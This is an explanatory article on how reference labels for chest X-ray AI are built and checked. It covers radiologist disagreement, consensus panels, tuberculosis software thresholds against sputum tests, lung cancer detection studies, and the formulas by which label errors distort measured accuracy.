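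These figures overstate the agreement between radiologists because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included their own. If three people tossed fair coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5. Airspace opacity was positive in 85% of the final labels, and three people marking films positive at random, often enough to reach that 85%, would each have a kappa of about 0.43. The reported 0.48 for airspace opacity is therefore weak evidence that the radiologists agreed more than they would by chance.

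The third dataset comes from a hospital in Eldoret, Kenya. For *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (2026), Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues collected three independent readings of 240 films: one from an American radiologist, one from a Kenyan radiologist and one from two American lung doctors working together. In 88% of cases, the three readings agreed on whether the film was abnormal. Agreement was lower on details that matter in tuberculosis, with a kappa of 0.31 for cavities in the lung and 0.16 for enlarged lymph nodes.

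| Finding | CheXthought | REVEAL-CXR | Kenyan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Lung nodule or lesion | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Opacity or infiltrate | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | – | – |

The columns are not directly comparable. The Kenyan readers worked from tablet photographs of the films and could answer "possible" for many findings, which may both have lowered agreement. Still, in all three datasets the radiologists agreed more on pneumothorax, effusion and heart size than on pale areas in the lung.

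Even pneumothorax can be hard for radiologists to detect. In a Google study, the same radiologists detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in films from Indian hospitals (Steiner and Shetty, 2019, *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*). Steiner and Shetty suggest that the Indian cases were harder.

### What discussion achieves

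Panels of three radiologists set the reference standard for that Google test. The radiologists read each film separately, then settled their differences in an anonymous online discussion designed to stop the most senior or forceful person from dominating. Consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after discussion, according to RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019). Steiner and Shetty write that discussion often led panels to keep difficult findings that only one radiologist had noticed at first. Google released the panels' labels for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 films.

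A 97% consensus does not show that the labels are right, because consensus would also rise if two less confident readers gave way to a third. Researchers could check for this by giving the same films to two panels that can't communicate with each other. If the readers are responding to something visible in the film, discussion within each panel should bring the two panels' labels closer together. Each panel may instead become unanimous while the two still disagree as much as before, if readers are just conforming.

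Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, which Google funded. Two separate panels of three American board-certified radiologists read 1,100 films from five Indian hospitals. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement. They calculated it for two randomly chosen individual readers, for the panels' majority votes, for the panels' labels after discussion, and for an "any reader" rule that calls a film positive if at least one of the three readers does.

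| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema, moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The majority votes were more consistent than the individual readers for every finding. Discussion brought the panels clearly closer than majority voting did on fractures and oedema, which suggests that readers were pointing out things the others could see. For opacity and pneumothorax, discussion resolved most disagreements within each panel but left the two panels about as far apart as their majority votes had been. For nodules, discussion moved the panels slightly further apart, because one panel more often chose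 a "hedge" answer, which the researchers counted as positive.

Discussion can give radiologists good reasons to change their answers, but separate panels can still reach opposite conclusions. In one case, a radiologist persuaded two colleagues that a heart was enlarged by measuring its width against that of the chest. In another, some readers in both panels saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, but after discussion one panel called it present and the other called it absent. Anyone testing an AI system against either label would have taken it for a settled consensus.

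The panels also ended up with different thresholds for calling a film positive. For every finding except fractures, the second panel marked 25 to 66 more films as positive than the first. No CT scans were available to check the labels, so even perfect agreement between the panels would show only that the labels were reproducible.

### Labels suggested by AI

The REVEAL-CXR radiologists reviewed labels suggested by AI. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller model matched them to the benchmark's 12 labels. The radiologists saw the X-ray and the suggested labels, but not the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". Wei and colleagues argue that this saves time and reduces omissions without lowering accuracy, because three radiologists check every study.

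The risk is anchoring, where a reader stays too close to the first answer they see. A radiologist who sees "pleural effusion" on the screen may look for an effusion, find it, click "Agree All" and overlook a small nodule that wasn't on the list. However, in 619 of the 1,000 studies, the majority of radiologists did not fully agree with the suggested labels.

However, the final benchmark includes none of those 619 studies. Wei and colleagues chose its 200 studies from the 381 in which at least two of the three radiologists had clicked "Agree All", where anchoring would go unnoticed. They couldn't measure it because they had no other group of radiologists label the same films without suggestions. The labels also depend on the original reports. If the reporting radiologist missed a nodule, the software would not have suggested it, and two of the three reviewers would have had to notice it themselves.

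The selection probably also makes the benchmark easier, because it removed many of the difficult, disputed films that Wei and colleagues say are valuable for testing AI. However, they favoured rarer findings and films with several findings. They also recorded whether two or all three radiologists had fully agreed, so testers can score the less certain labels separately.

### Which disagreements more readers can fix

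Some disagreements arise because a reader overlooks something that is plain once a colleague points it out. In *Prevention is better than cure* (2023), an expert checked ten VinDr-CXR films with no marked findings from each of the 17 radiologists and found many missing annotations. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, when any reader in the first panel reported a fracture, the others generally accepted it after discussion.

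Adding readers reduces the number of overlooked findings, but how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose each reader has a 20% chance of overlooking a visible fracture, independently of the others. A majority vote of three would miss it about 10% of the time, while the "any reader" rule, which counts a fracture if at least one reader reports it, would miss it less than 1% of the time. The "any reader" rule also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture on 5% of normal films, the rule would do so on 14%, compared with less than 1% for the majority vote. Duggan and colleagues recommend the "any reader" rule for fractures, where a miss can do immediate harm.

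Other disagreements come from unclear definitions. Two radiologists may see the same slightly blurred vessels, and one calls them normal while the other calls them mild oedema. Labels can also overlap, as consolidation and infiltration do in VinDr-CXR. Adding readers shows how opinion divides, but a written rule is needed to settle which label applies. Wei and colleagues give such rules for some findings. For example, they define a nodule as measuring at most 3 centimetres and anything larger as a mass.

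Sharma and colleagues think unclear labels cause most of the disagreement in CheXthought. Their evidence is that fractures and "pleural other" were both rare, yet kappa was 0.70 for fractures and only 0.23 for "pleural other". But their method may exaggerate the disagreement, because readers described the films in their own words and the researchers then matched the descriptions to labels. A reader who wrote "pleural plaque" and one who wrote "scarring" might have seen the same thing.

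Plainer labels can improve agreement. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists read 100 films twice and agreed best on broad labels that described the appearance rather than the cause. But definitions can't remove all the variation. A radiologist's agreement with their own earlier reading ranged from 0.26 to 1 on a version of kappa, depending on the label.

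Faint signs are the hardest to label correctly, and a majority vote can make the labels less accurate. Suppose a nodule is real but so faint that each radiologist has only a 35% chance of reporting it. A majority of three would report it 28% of the time, and a majority of five 24%. Adding readers makes the wrong negative label more stable and makes it look more authoritative. Duggan and colleagues suggest that another kind of imaging may be needed to determine whether a nodule is present.

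## CT, laboratory tests and later diagnosis as the standard

All the labels described so far come from someone looking at the chest X-ray, so they can't reveal mistakes that the software shares with those readers. Finding those mistakes requires a standard that doesn't depend on the X-ray.

In an invented example, CT scans confirm that 100 patients have a lung nodule. A radiologist and an AI system each read the patients' X-rays.

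| | System reports the nodule | System misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reports the nodule | 60 | 10 |
| Radiologist misses it | 5 | 25 |

With the radiologist as the reference standard, the system detects 60 of 70 nodules, a sensitivity of 86%. The five nodules that only the system found count as false alarms, and the 25 that both missed count as correct negatives. CT shows all 100 nodules, including those 25, so with CT as the standard, the system's sensitivity is 65% and the radiologist's is 70%.

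### Three kinds of outside evidence

One possible standard is a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray. How soon depends on the finding. A tumour usually changes little in a month, but a doctor can drain an effusion in an hour, and a small pneumothorax may close within days. Radiologists sometimes misread CT scans too, but a rib that hid a nodule on the X-ray won't hide it on the CT.

Laboratory tests can prove an infection without anyone interpreting an image, but they work well for only some diseases. In many patients with ordinary pneumonia, for example, they never identify the germ.

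The third option is to use later diagnoses as the standard. Researchers check hospital records or a cancer registry, a database of the cancers diagnosed in a region, to see whether patients with a "normal" X-ray were later diagnosed with cancer. This can cover patients who never had a scan, but the researchers have to choose how long to wait. Some missed cancers will still be undiagnosed after six months, but if the researchers wait five years, they will also count some cancers that started after the X-ray, when the "normal" reading was correct at the time.

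### Tuberculosis software against sputum tests

Tuberculosis (TB) is a good test case because a laboratory can confirm it and because many countries with a lot of TB have few radiologists. In a typical screening programme, software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for testing. The Xpert test checks the sputum for DNA from the TB bacterium, while for a culture the laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. The World Health Organization (WHO) target for screening tests is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

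Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, compared 12 commercial products on films from a national survey in South Africa. They included all 258 available people with a positive Xpert test or culture, and 516 randomly chosen people without one. The developers had access to only four trial files, which the researchers excluded from the test, so they couldn't tune their products to the test images. Two products, Lunit and Nexus, had AUCs near 0.9, and three others had AUCs below 0.8.

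A larger study of a single product was less encouraging. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, pooled five South African community screening studies and ran CAD4TB version 7 on the films of 501 people with TB and 938 without. The AUC was 0.83. To reach 90% sensitivity, they had to accept a specificity of 44.9%, far short of WHO's target. (The two studies have several researchers in common and may share some patients.)

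Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have TB, and the software performs as it did for Scott and colleagues.

| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85% |
| Specificity | 44.9% | 54.1% |
| People with TB sent for a sputum test | 180 | 170 |
| People with TB missed | 20 | 30 |
| People without TB sent for a sputum test | about 5,400 | about 4,500 |

Even at the lower threshold, 4,400 people avoid a sputum test. The researchers estimated that, compared with giving everyone an Xpert test, using the software first would cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20–53% but find fewer cases.

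Sputum tests can also be wrong. Of the 258 people whom Qin and colleagues counted as having TB, 57 had a negative culture and 38 a negative Xpert test. Some people with early disease cough up too few bacteria for either test to detect, so a system that correctly flags their X-rays is recorded as giving a false positive. But these errors have little to do with how the X-ray looks, so there is no particular reason to expect the software or the radiologist to make the same ones.

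### How the software compares with human readers

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) compared software with two TB clinicians, one expert and one less experienced, who read the films without knowing the Xpert results. The researchers set each product's threshold so that its sensitivity equalled a given reader's, then compared the rest of its performance with that reader's. Six of the 12 products did about as well as the expert. Only three did significantly better than the less experienced reader.

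WHO reached a similar view when it first recommended such software in 2021. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert group considered three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. Each product's threshold gave 90% sensitivity against laboratory tests, and the group compared the product's specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The ranges for software and humans overlapped substantially, so the group concluded that there was little difference.

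That is fairly weak evidence of equality, because the ranges combined results from different populations. Software could be five points worse than the human readers in every population and the two ranges would still overlap. However, members of the group pointed out that in many places the X-rays are read by general practitioners, who may be less skilled than the readers in the studies.

The comparison also covers only TB. A person with lung cancer may get a low TB score and go home, when a human reader might have noticed the tumour.

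### Why each programme needs its own threshold

A score of 0.5 means different things on different products. Some manufacturers recommend it as the threshold because it is the midpoint of the scale. In the study by Qin and colleagues, the median score of people with TB was 0.95 on JF CXR-2 but 0.46 on ChestEye and 0.45 on XrayAME. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed more than half of the TB cases on ChestEye and XrayAME. Thresholds also shifted between versions of the same product, so a software update can change how many cases a programme misses.

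The same product can need different thresholds for different groups of people. The developer of CAD4TB version 7 set its threshold at 50 out of 100, but Scott and colleagues needed a threshold of 5 to detect 90% of cases. One likely reason is that community screening finds milder disease than clinics see. The software separated TB from non-TB less well in people without symptoms (AUC 0.79, against 0.85 in people with symptoms) and in people with HIV (0.76, against 0.85 in people without HIV). HIV can change how TB looks on an X-ray. Scars from earlier TB also make interpretation harder because they can look like active disease.

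Patient populations differ a great deal between countries. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) tested another product on 1,890 people, of whom 37% had HIV, 24% had had TB before and 92% had symptoms. A threshold that works for this group may be wrong for a survey in which most people have no symptoms.

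Money and laboratory capacity also affect the choice of threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila that started CAD4TB at a threshold of 25 to match its radiologists, who had been sending 35% of people for sputum tests. Two weeks later the share had risen to 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months the team raised it again, to 32, and referrals fell below 25%.

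### WHO's current position

WHO (2025) has kept its 2021 recommendation that programmes may use the software in place of human readers to screen people aged 15 and over for TB. The recommendation is conditional, so it may not suit every programme. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

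Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that, even for approved software, WHO wants programmes to run a short local study to check that the chosen threshold reaches the intended sensitivity and to estimate how many sputum tests it will generate. Programmes should check again after a major software update.

In September 2026, WHO (2026) extended prequalification, its scheme for vetting medical products, to TB screening technologies. A draft specification from WHO (2024) would require manufacturers to show that their software detects TB consistently, but not that patients do better when a programme uses it. WHO leaves whether patients benefit to separate studies by health ministries and programme managers.

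### Partial verification

An independent standard helps only if researchers apply it to the right people. In partial verification, they check only some cases against the better standard and miss errors in the rest. The problem is worst when who gets checked depends on the X-ray result.

This happened in the South African survey, which screened 35,191 people but asked for sputum only if a person had symptoms or a physician thought the film looked like TB. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people who weren't asked for sputum may have had TB. We can use their counts to calculate how the missing tests affected the physicians' apparent sensitivity.

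| | With symptoms | Without symptoms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with confirmed TB | 110 | 148 | 258 |
| Physician called the film abnormal | 92 | 148 | 240 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 84% | 100% | 93% |

The 100% for people without symptoms is an artefact, because they could enter the table only if a physician had called their film abnormal, which excluded anyone the physicians had missed. The 84% for people with symptoms is more believable, because they were due a sputum test whatever their film looked like.

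The software's sensitivity probably looks too high for the same reason, since the software would often have given low scores to films that seemed clear to a physician. Its specificity may look too low because the sample contains no healthy people with clear films and no symptoms, who should be the easiest for software to call negative.

The remedy is to test people regardless of what their X-ray shows. According to EMJ's *Computer-Aided Detection Shows Promise for Tuberculosis Screening*, researchers in South Africa gave 483 people living with TB patients both an X-ray and sputum tests at the start, then followed them for a median of 4.6 years. This let the researchers separate TB that was already present from TB that developed later. Testing everyone is expensive in a national survey. If 2% of people have TB, finding 258 cases would take about 12,900 sputum tests, even if the tests never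 missed a case. A cheaper design is to test everyone the software flags plus a random sample of the others, then scale up the number of cases found in that sample.

Without such a sample, a programme can't tell how many more TB cases it misses when it raises the threshold. In Manila, the share of screened people with a positive Xpert test fell from 4.9% before the last increase to 4.2% after it, or seven fewer cases per 1,000 people. The software may have missed these cases, or fewer of the people screened after the increase may have had TB. Only people above the threshold gave sputum, so the figures in Min don't show which explanation is right.

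### Lung cancers that radiologists miss

The usual proof of lung cancer is a biopsy, often after a CT scan. Researchers can start from patients with proven cancer and look back at their old X-rays. In a study at a Thai hospital, 18% of patients newly diagnosed with lung cancer had an earlier X-ray whose original report had missed the cancer, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Detects Pulmonary Nodules Three Years Before Lung Cancer Symptoms*. The average delay was 32 months and the longest was eight years.

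The 18% is a rough figure. The researchers used Qure.ai's qXR to find the missed cancers, so the figure leaves out any that both qXR and the radiologist overlooked, which an independent standard should reveal. It may also include some false misses, since a spot on an eight-year-old film might have been a harmless scar in the same part of the lung as the later cancer. The figure is a share of patients at one hospital, not the chance that a radiologist will miss a cancer on any given film.

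*AI-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis Promises Enhanced Cancer Detection* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) describes a Cleveland study that also began with known misses. The researchers ran a version of qXR on old X-rays in which the first readers had reported no nodule, from patients in whom CT and biopsy later confirmed lung cancer. This design can show how many of the radiologists' misses the software would catch, but not which of the two is better, because it leaves out cancers that the radiologists found and the software might have missed. The X-rays also came from a teaching collection, and teachers are likely to save misses that look clear in hindsight.

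Including patients with and without cancer avoids that problem. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of seven products in 5,235 patients, of whom 1.4% (about 73) had lung cancer. All seven products had a European CE mark, but their performance varied considerably. With so few cancer cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so small differences in sensitivity between products could be due to chance.

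### 209 cancers among half a million X-rays

A much larger study, presented at a European Society for Medical Oncology congress in late 2026, ran AI on routine chest X-rays taken for any reason, including injuries, at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel also reviewed those the AI had flagged, and patients with suspicious findings had tests such as CT or biopsy. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the software analysed 494,688 X-rays. The reviewers selected 4,288 for follow-up, and doctors found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, according to Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*.

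These figures give the yield, which is the number of cancers found relative to the number of people examined. It was 0.42 per 1,000 X-rays, or 4.9% of those selected for follow-up. Calculating sensitivity would also require the number of cancers among the other 490,400 X-rays, and the study did not follow those patients up. Sensitivity could therefore be high or low with the same 209 cancers found.

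| Undiagnosed cancers among the other 490,400 X-rays | Sensitivity of the AI and reviewers together |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 49 (1 in 10,000) | 81% |
| 490 (1 in 1,000) | 30% |

The last row implies a total of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 X-rays, which is plausible. The LungIMPACT trial in five British hospitals recorded 558 lung cancers and 93,326 X-rays, about 6 per 1,000, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Its patients may have been at higher risk, though. Looking up all the Central and Eastern European patients in cancer registries a year or two later would give a much better estimate. Studies of software that clears normal films have the same gap if nobody checks the films it clears.

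Radiologists were reading the films anyway and would have reported some of the 209 cancers unaided. The study had no comparison group without AI to show how many.

Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, argued that the approach finds cancers earlier. He is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech company that develops chest X-ray software, so he has an interest in the result. Among patients newly diagnosed with lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of those whose cancer was already known or treated. But known cancers have had more time to spread, so this gap would probably exist without AI. A fairer comparison would be with patients newly diagnosed in the usual way at similar hospitals.

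His other argument is stronger. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5% were outside the Czech CT screening programme's age limits of 55 to 75, so it would not have invited them for a scan.

### Cancers that no X-ray shows

Some tumours are too small or too well hidden to appear on a chest X-ray. When CT or a later diagnosis is the standard, these tumours count as misses for both the software and the radiologist. To judge both more fairly, researchers can re-examine each X-ray alongside the CT and exclude any cancers they still can't see on the X-ray.

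Suppose 100 patients have cancer, 70 of the tumours are visible on the X-ray in hindsight, and a system detects 56 of those 70. Its sensitivity is 80% for visible cancers and 56% for all cancers. The 56% is the relevant figure for a patient who wants to know how far a clear X-ray rules out cancer. The 80% is useful for comparing the system with another reader, but it depends on someone's judgement of which tumours are visible, and a faint shadow is much easier to see once the CT has shown where to look.

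## How errors in the labels distort measured accuracy

Few testers have a CT scan or a sputum test for every patient, so most have to use labels from reports or readers, and some of those labels are wrong. How much these errors distort measured accuracy depends on how common the finding is and whether the AI makes its mistakes on the same films.

### When the errors are independent

In a hypothetical test, 2,000 of 40,000 X-rays (5%) show a pneumothorax. The AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The AI's errors are independent of the errors in the reference standard, so a wrong label on an X-ray doesn't make the AI any more or less likely to misread it.

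| | Films | AI positive | AI negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, labelled positive | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 |
| No pneumothorax, labelled positive | 1,900 | 95 | 1,805 |
| Pneumothorax, labelled negative | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| No pneumothorax, labelled negative | 36,100 | 1,805 | 34,295 |

The tester can only compare the AI's answers with the labels. The AI agrees with 1,805 of the 3,700 positive labels, so its apparent sensitivity is 49%, even though it detects 95% of pneumothoraces. It agrees with 34,305 of the 36,300 negative labels, so its apparent specificity is 94.5%.

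Because pneumothorax is rare, false positive labels can outnumber true ones. A 5% error rate among 38,000 films without a pneumothorax produces 1,900 false positive labels, compared with 1,800 true ones. The AI correctly rejects nearly all of the 1,900, but the tester counts each rejection as a miss.

In general, if P is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Rse and Rsp are those of the reference standard:

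Apparent sensitivity = [P × Rse × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Rsp) × (1 − Sp)] / [P × Rse + (1 − P) × (1 − Rsp)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − P) × Rsp × Sp + P × (1 − Rse) × (1 − Se)] / [(1 − P) × Rsp + P × (1 − Rse)]

A perfect system would have an apparent sensitivity of 48.6% (1,800 out of 3,700). That is slightly lower than the figure for the system that is right 95% of the time, because 95 of that system's false alarms coincide with false labels and count as correct. The perfect system would do better only on apparent specificity (99.4% against 94.5%).

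Label errors also lower the apparent AUC. With independent errors, it equals 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1), where PPV and NPV are the predictive values of the labels. The multiplier here is 0.48, so a system with a true AUC of 0.98 would appear to have one of 0.73. The better of two systems should still have the higher apparent AUC, but its lead would be about half the real one, so chance could more easily reverse their order.

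Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem for labels that a language model extracts from reports. At 10% prevalence, a labeller that found every case but had a specificity of 90% cut a perfect AI's apparent sensitivity to 53%. (The paper's abstract pairs that figure with a specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.) Conversely, at 90% prevalence, a labeller sensitivity of 90% cut the perfect AI's apparent specificity to 53%. The researchers therefore advise developers to prioritise specificity when writing labelling prompts for rare findings.

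### When the AI shares the errors

It is often unrealistic to assume that an AI's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Radiologists and AIs can both easily miss a faint line at the top of the lung, and both can misread a fold of skin. An AI may also learn to repeat the errors of the software that labelled its training images, and then be tested on labels from the same software.

In the next table, the AI and the reference standard are as accurate as before, and only the overlap between their errors changes. In the middle row, half of the AI's misses and half of its false alarms occur on films whose labels contain the same error.

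| Overlap of errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 94.5% |
| Half of the AI's errors shared | 73% | 97.0% |
| All of the AI's errors shared | 100% | 99.7% |

The bias has reversed in the last row, where a system with a true sensitivity of 95% appears to detect every case. Specificity is already overstated in the middle row. Sensitivity is overstated only with much more overlap between the AI's errors and the label errors, because there are so many false positive labels. The AI would have to repeat at least 90% of them before its apparent sensitivity exceeded 95%.

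Findings missed by both the AI and the reference standard inflate measured sensitivity more easily when the reference standard has few false positives. In the earlier example of 100 nodules confirmed by CT, the AI's true sensitivity was 65%, but it measured 86% against the radiologist's readings. Overstating sensitivity is worse for patient safety than understating it, because it hides dangerous misses.

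Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest sensitivity and specificity that could be measured for an AI whose true values are both 80%, at 30% prevalence, when the labeller's are both 90%. If the AI's errors overlap with the labeller's as little as possible, the AI's measured sensitivity is 62% and its measured specificity is 74%. If they overlap as much as possible, the paper's counts give 91% and 89%, although its figure prints 82% and 95%. In their random trials, measured accuracy was mostly too low, and they describe label noise as biasing results downwards. But that bias arises because they generated the AI's and the labeller's errors independently in those trials.

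An experiment on knee X-rays suggests that an AI can seem more helpful than it is when the test labels share its errors. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI trained on a public dataset's labels. When the students were scored against labels from the same dataset, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them borderline. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

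That is consistent with students getting credit for copying the AI's mistakes, but it is far from proof. Dropping 23 films would have made any real benefit harder to detect, and the new panel's members agreed poorly before they discussed the films (kappa 0.18 on the five-grade scale).

A radiologist who helps set a reference standard is bound to share some of its errors. To prevent this, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared each of five CheXpert readers with the votes of the other four. This method labels slightly fewer films positive, because it requires three positive votes out of four, while the usual majority requires three out of five.

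### Training labels and test labels

The same random errors do less harm in training than in testing. A network that trains on enough films learns roughly the average label for films that look alike. Suppose a share q of the films with a certain appearance really show a pneumothorax, and the labels have the error rates of the invented reference standard. The average label is then

0.90 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.85 × q.

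A film that certainly shows no pneumothorax gets a score of 0.05 and one with an unmistakable pneumothorax gets 0.90, but the films rank in the same order as with perfect labels. The developer needs more films and a different threshold, but the system may still be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

Label errors do not average out in a test, because each answer is marked against a single label. Increasing the test set from 40,000 films to four million would narrow the confidence interval around the apparent sensitivity, but the figure would still be 49%.

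Averaging over many labels removes only errors that are unrelated to the film's appearance. If the radiologists at a hospital regularly leave small effusions out of their reports, the average label for a small effusion is close to "absent", and the network learns to predict that. More training data from that hospital won't help. Test labels from the same hospital will have the same omissions, so the network will be scored as correct when it misses a small effusion that the report left out.

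### Correcting the score

A tester who knows the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity can run the formulas backwards. Let N be the number of films, L the number labelled positive, A the number the AI calls positive, and B the number that are positive on both. If the errors are independent:

True sensitivity = [B − (1 − Rsp) × A] / [L − (1 − Rsp) × N]

True specificity = 1 − [Rse × A − B] / [Rse × N − L]

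In the example, L is 3,700, A is 3,800 and B is 1,805, so the sensitivity is (1,805 − 190) / (3,700 − 2,000) = 1,615 / 1,700, which is the correct 95%.

When the finding is rare, a small error in the labels' assumed specificity can make the correction badly wrong. If the true specificity is 95% but the tester assumes 96%, the corrected sensitivity drops to 79%. If the tester assumes 94%, it rises to an impossible 121%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the tester would need to check about 1,800 films without the finding against a better standard. The formula also fails when the AI and the labels make the same errors. If the labels share half of the AI's errors, it gives 148%. The tester can tell that a result above 100% is wrong, but a smaller mistake can produce a wrong result that looks plausible.

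### Latent class models

Often nobody knows how accurate the reference standard is. A latent class model is meant to estimate its error rates together with those of the AI and the disease prevalence. As *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains, the model treats the patient's true disease status as an unobserved variable that determines how likely each test is to be positive. The Dawid-Skene method for combining readers' labels is a latent class model.

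This can work only if the data provide at least as many independent proportions as the model has unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests produce four combinations of results, which give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Many different sets of values would therefore fit the data equally well. Three tests produce eight combinations and seven independent proportions, just enough for the seven unknowns, provided that the tests err independently.

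Allowing for shared errors adds up to two unknowns for each pair of tests, so three tests would have up to 13 in total. Researchers then have to add assumptions to make the problem solvable. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* works through a case in which patients had the same bowel cancer test twice and researchers then checked cancer records. Three assumptions cut the unknowns to six: the test was equally accurate both times, the records contained no false cancers, and errors in the records were unrelated to errors in the test.

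Latent class models can work well when the tests detect a disease in different ways. The study *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* applied them to five tests for the gut infection campylobacter in 623 patient samples. Laboratories had treated bacterial culture as the standard, so when culture missed an infection, a correct positive on a newer test counted as a false alarm. The best-fitting model, which allowed for shared errors among three tests that use the same chemistry, estimated the sensitivity of two newer tests at 98.5% and 97.2%. Comparison with culture had understated the accuracy of every test. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, warn that different assumptions about shared errors can lead to inconsistent accuracy estimates, and that researchers rarely check those assumptions thoroughly.

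The simple version of the model is a poor fit for chest X-rays. If the three "tests" are an AI, a radiologist and the original report, all three depend on the same image, and the AI may have learned from reports. If all three miss the same nodule, the model will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Adding a CT scan or laboratory test for some patients would help far more than adding another reader of the same X-ray.

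### Splitting the score by agreement

Another option is to keep the labels as they are and measure accuracy separately on the films with the most and least certain labels. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a single overall score can make a weak system look as good as an expert, because even experts score badly on disputed films.

They model a radiologist's answer as the flip of a biased coin, with a probability p of matching the majority label. If three of five radiologists call a film positive, p is 0.6. If four do, p is 0.8. A radiologist's expected accuracy is then p. On 100 films with a p of 0.6, a radiologist is 98% likely to match at least 50 labels but has almost no chance of matching 80. With a p of 0.9, the chance of matching at least 80 is 99%. Someone guessing at random would match about 50 in either case, so disputed films do little to distinguish an expert from someone who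 is guessing.

F1 also depends on m, the share of films with a positive label:

Expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With a p of 0.9, the expected F1 falls from 0.90 when half the films are positive to 0.64 when 10% are and 0.15 when 1% are, even though the reader's accuracy stays the same.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on the CheXpert test set, which has votes from five radiologists for each label and answers from three other radiologists. They asked GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini Pro whether the patient had each of nine findings, and grouped the films by how the five radiologists had voted. The table shows F1 scores for four of the findings, and its last column gives the average for the other three radiologists.

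| Finding | Vote | Films | Positive | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 58% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 46% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 51% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 37% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
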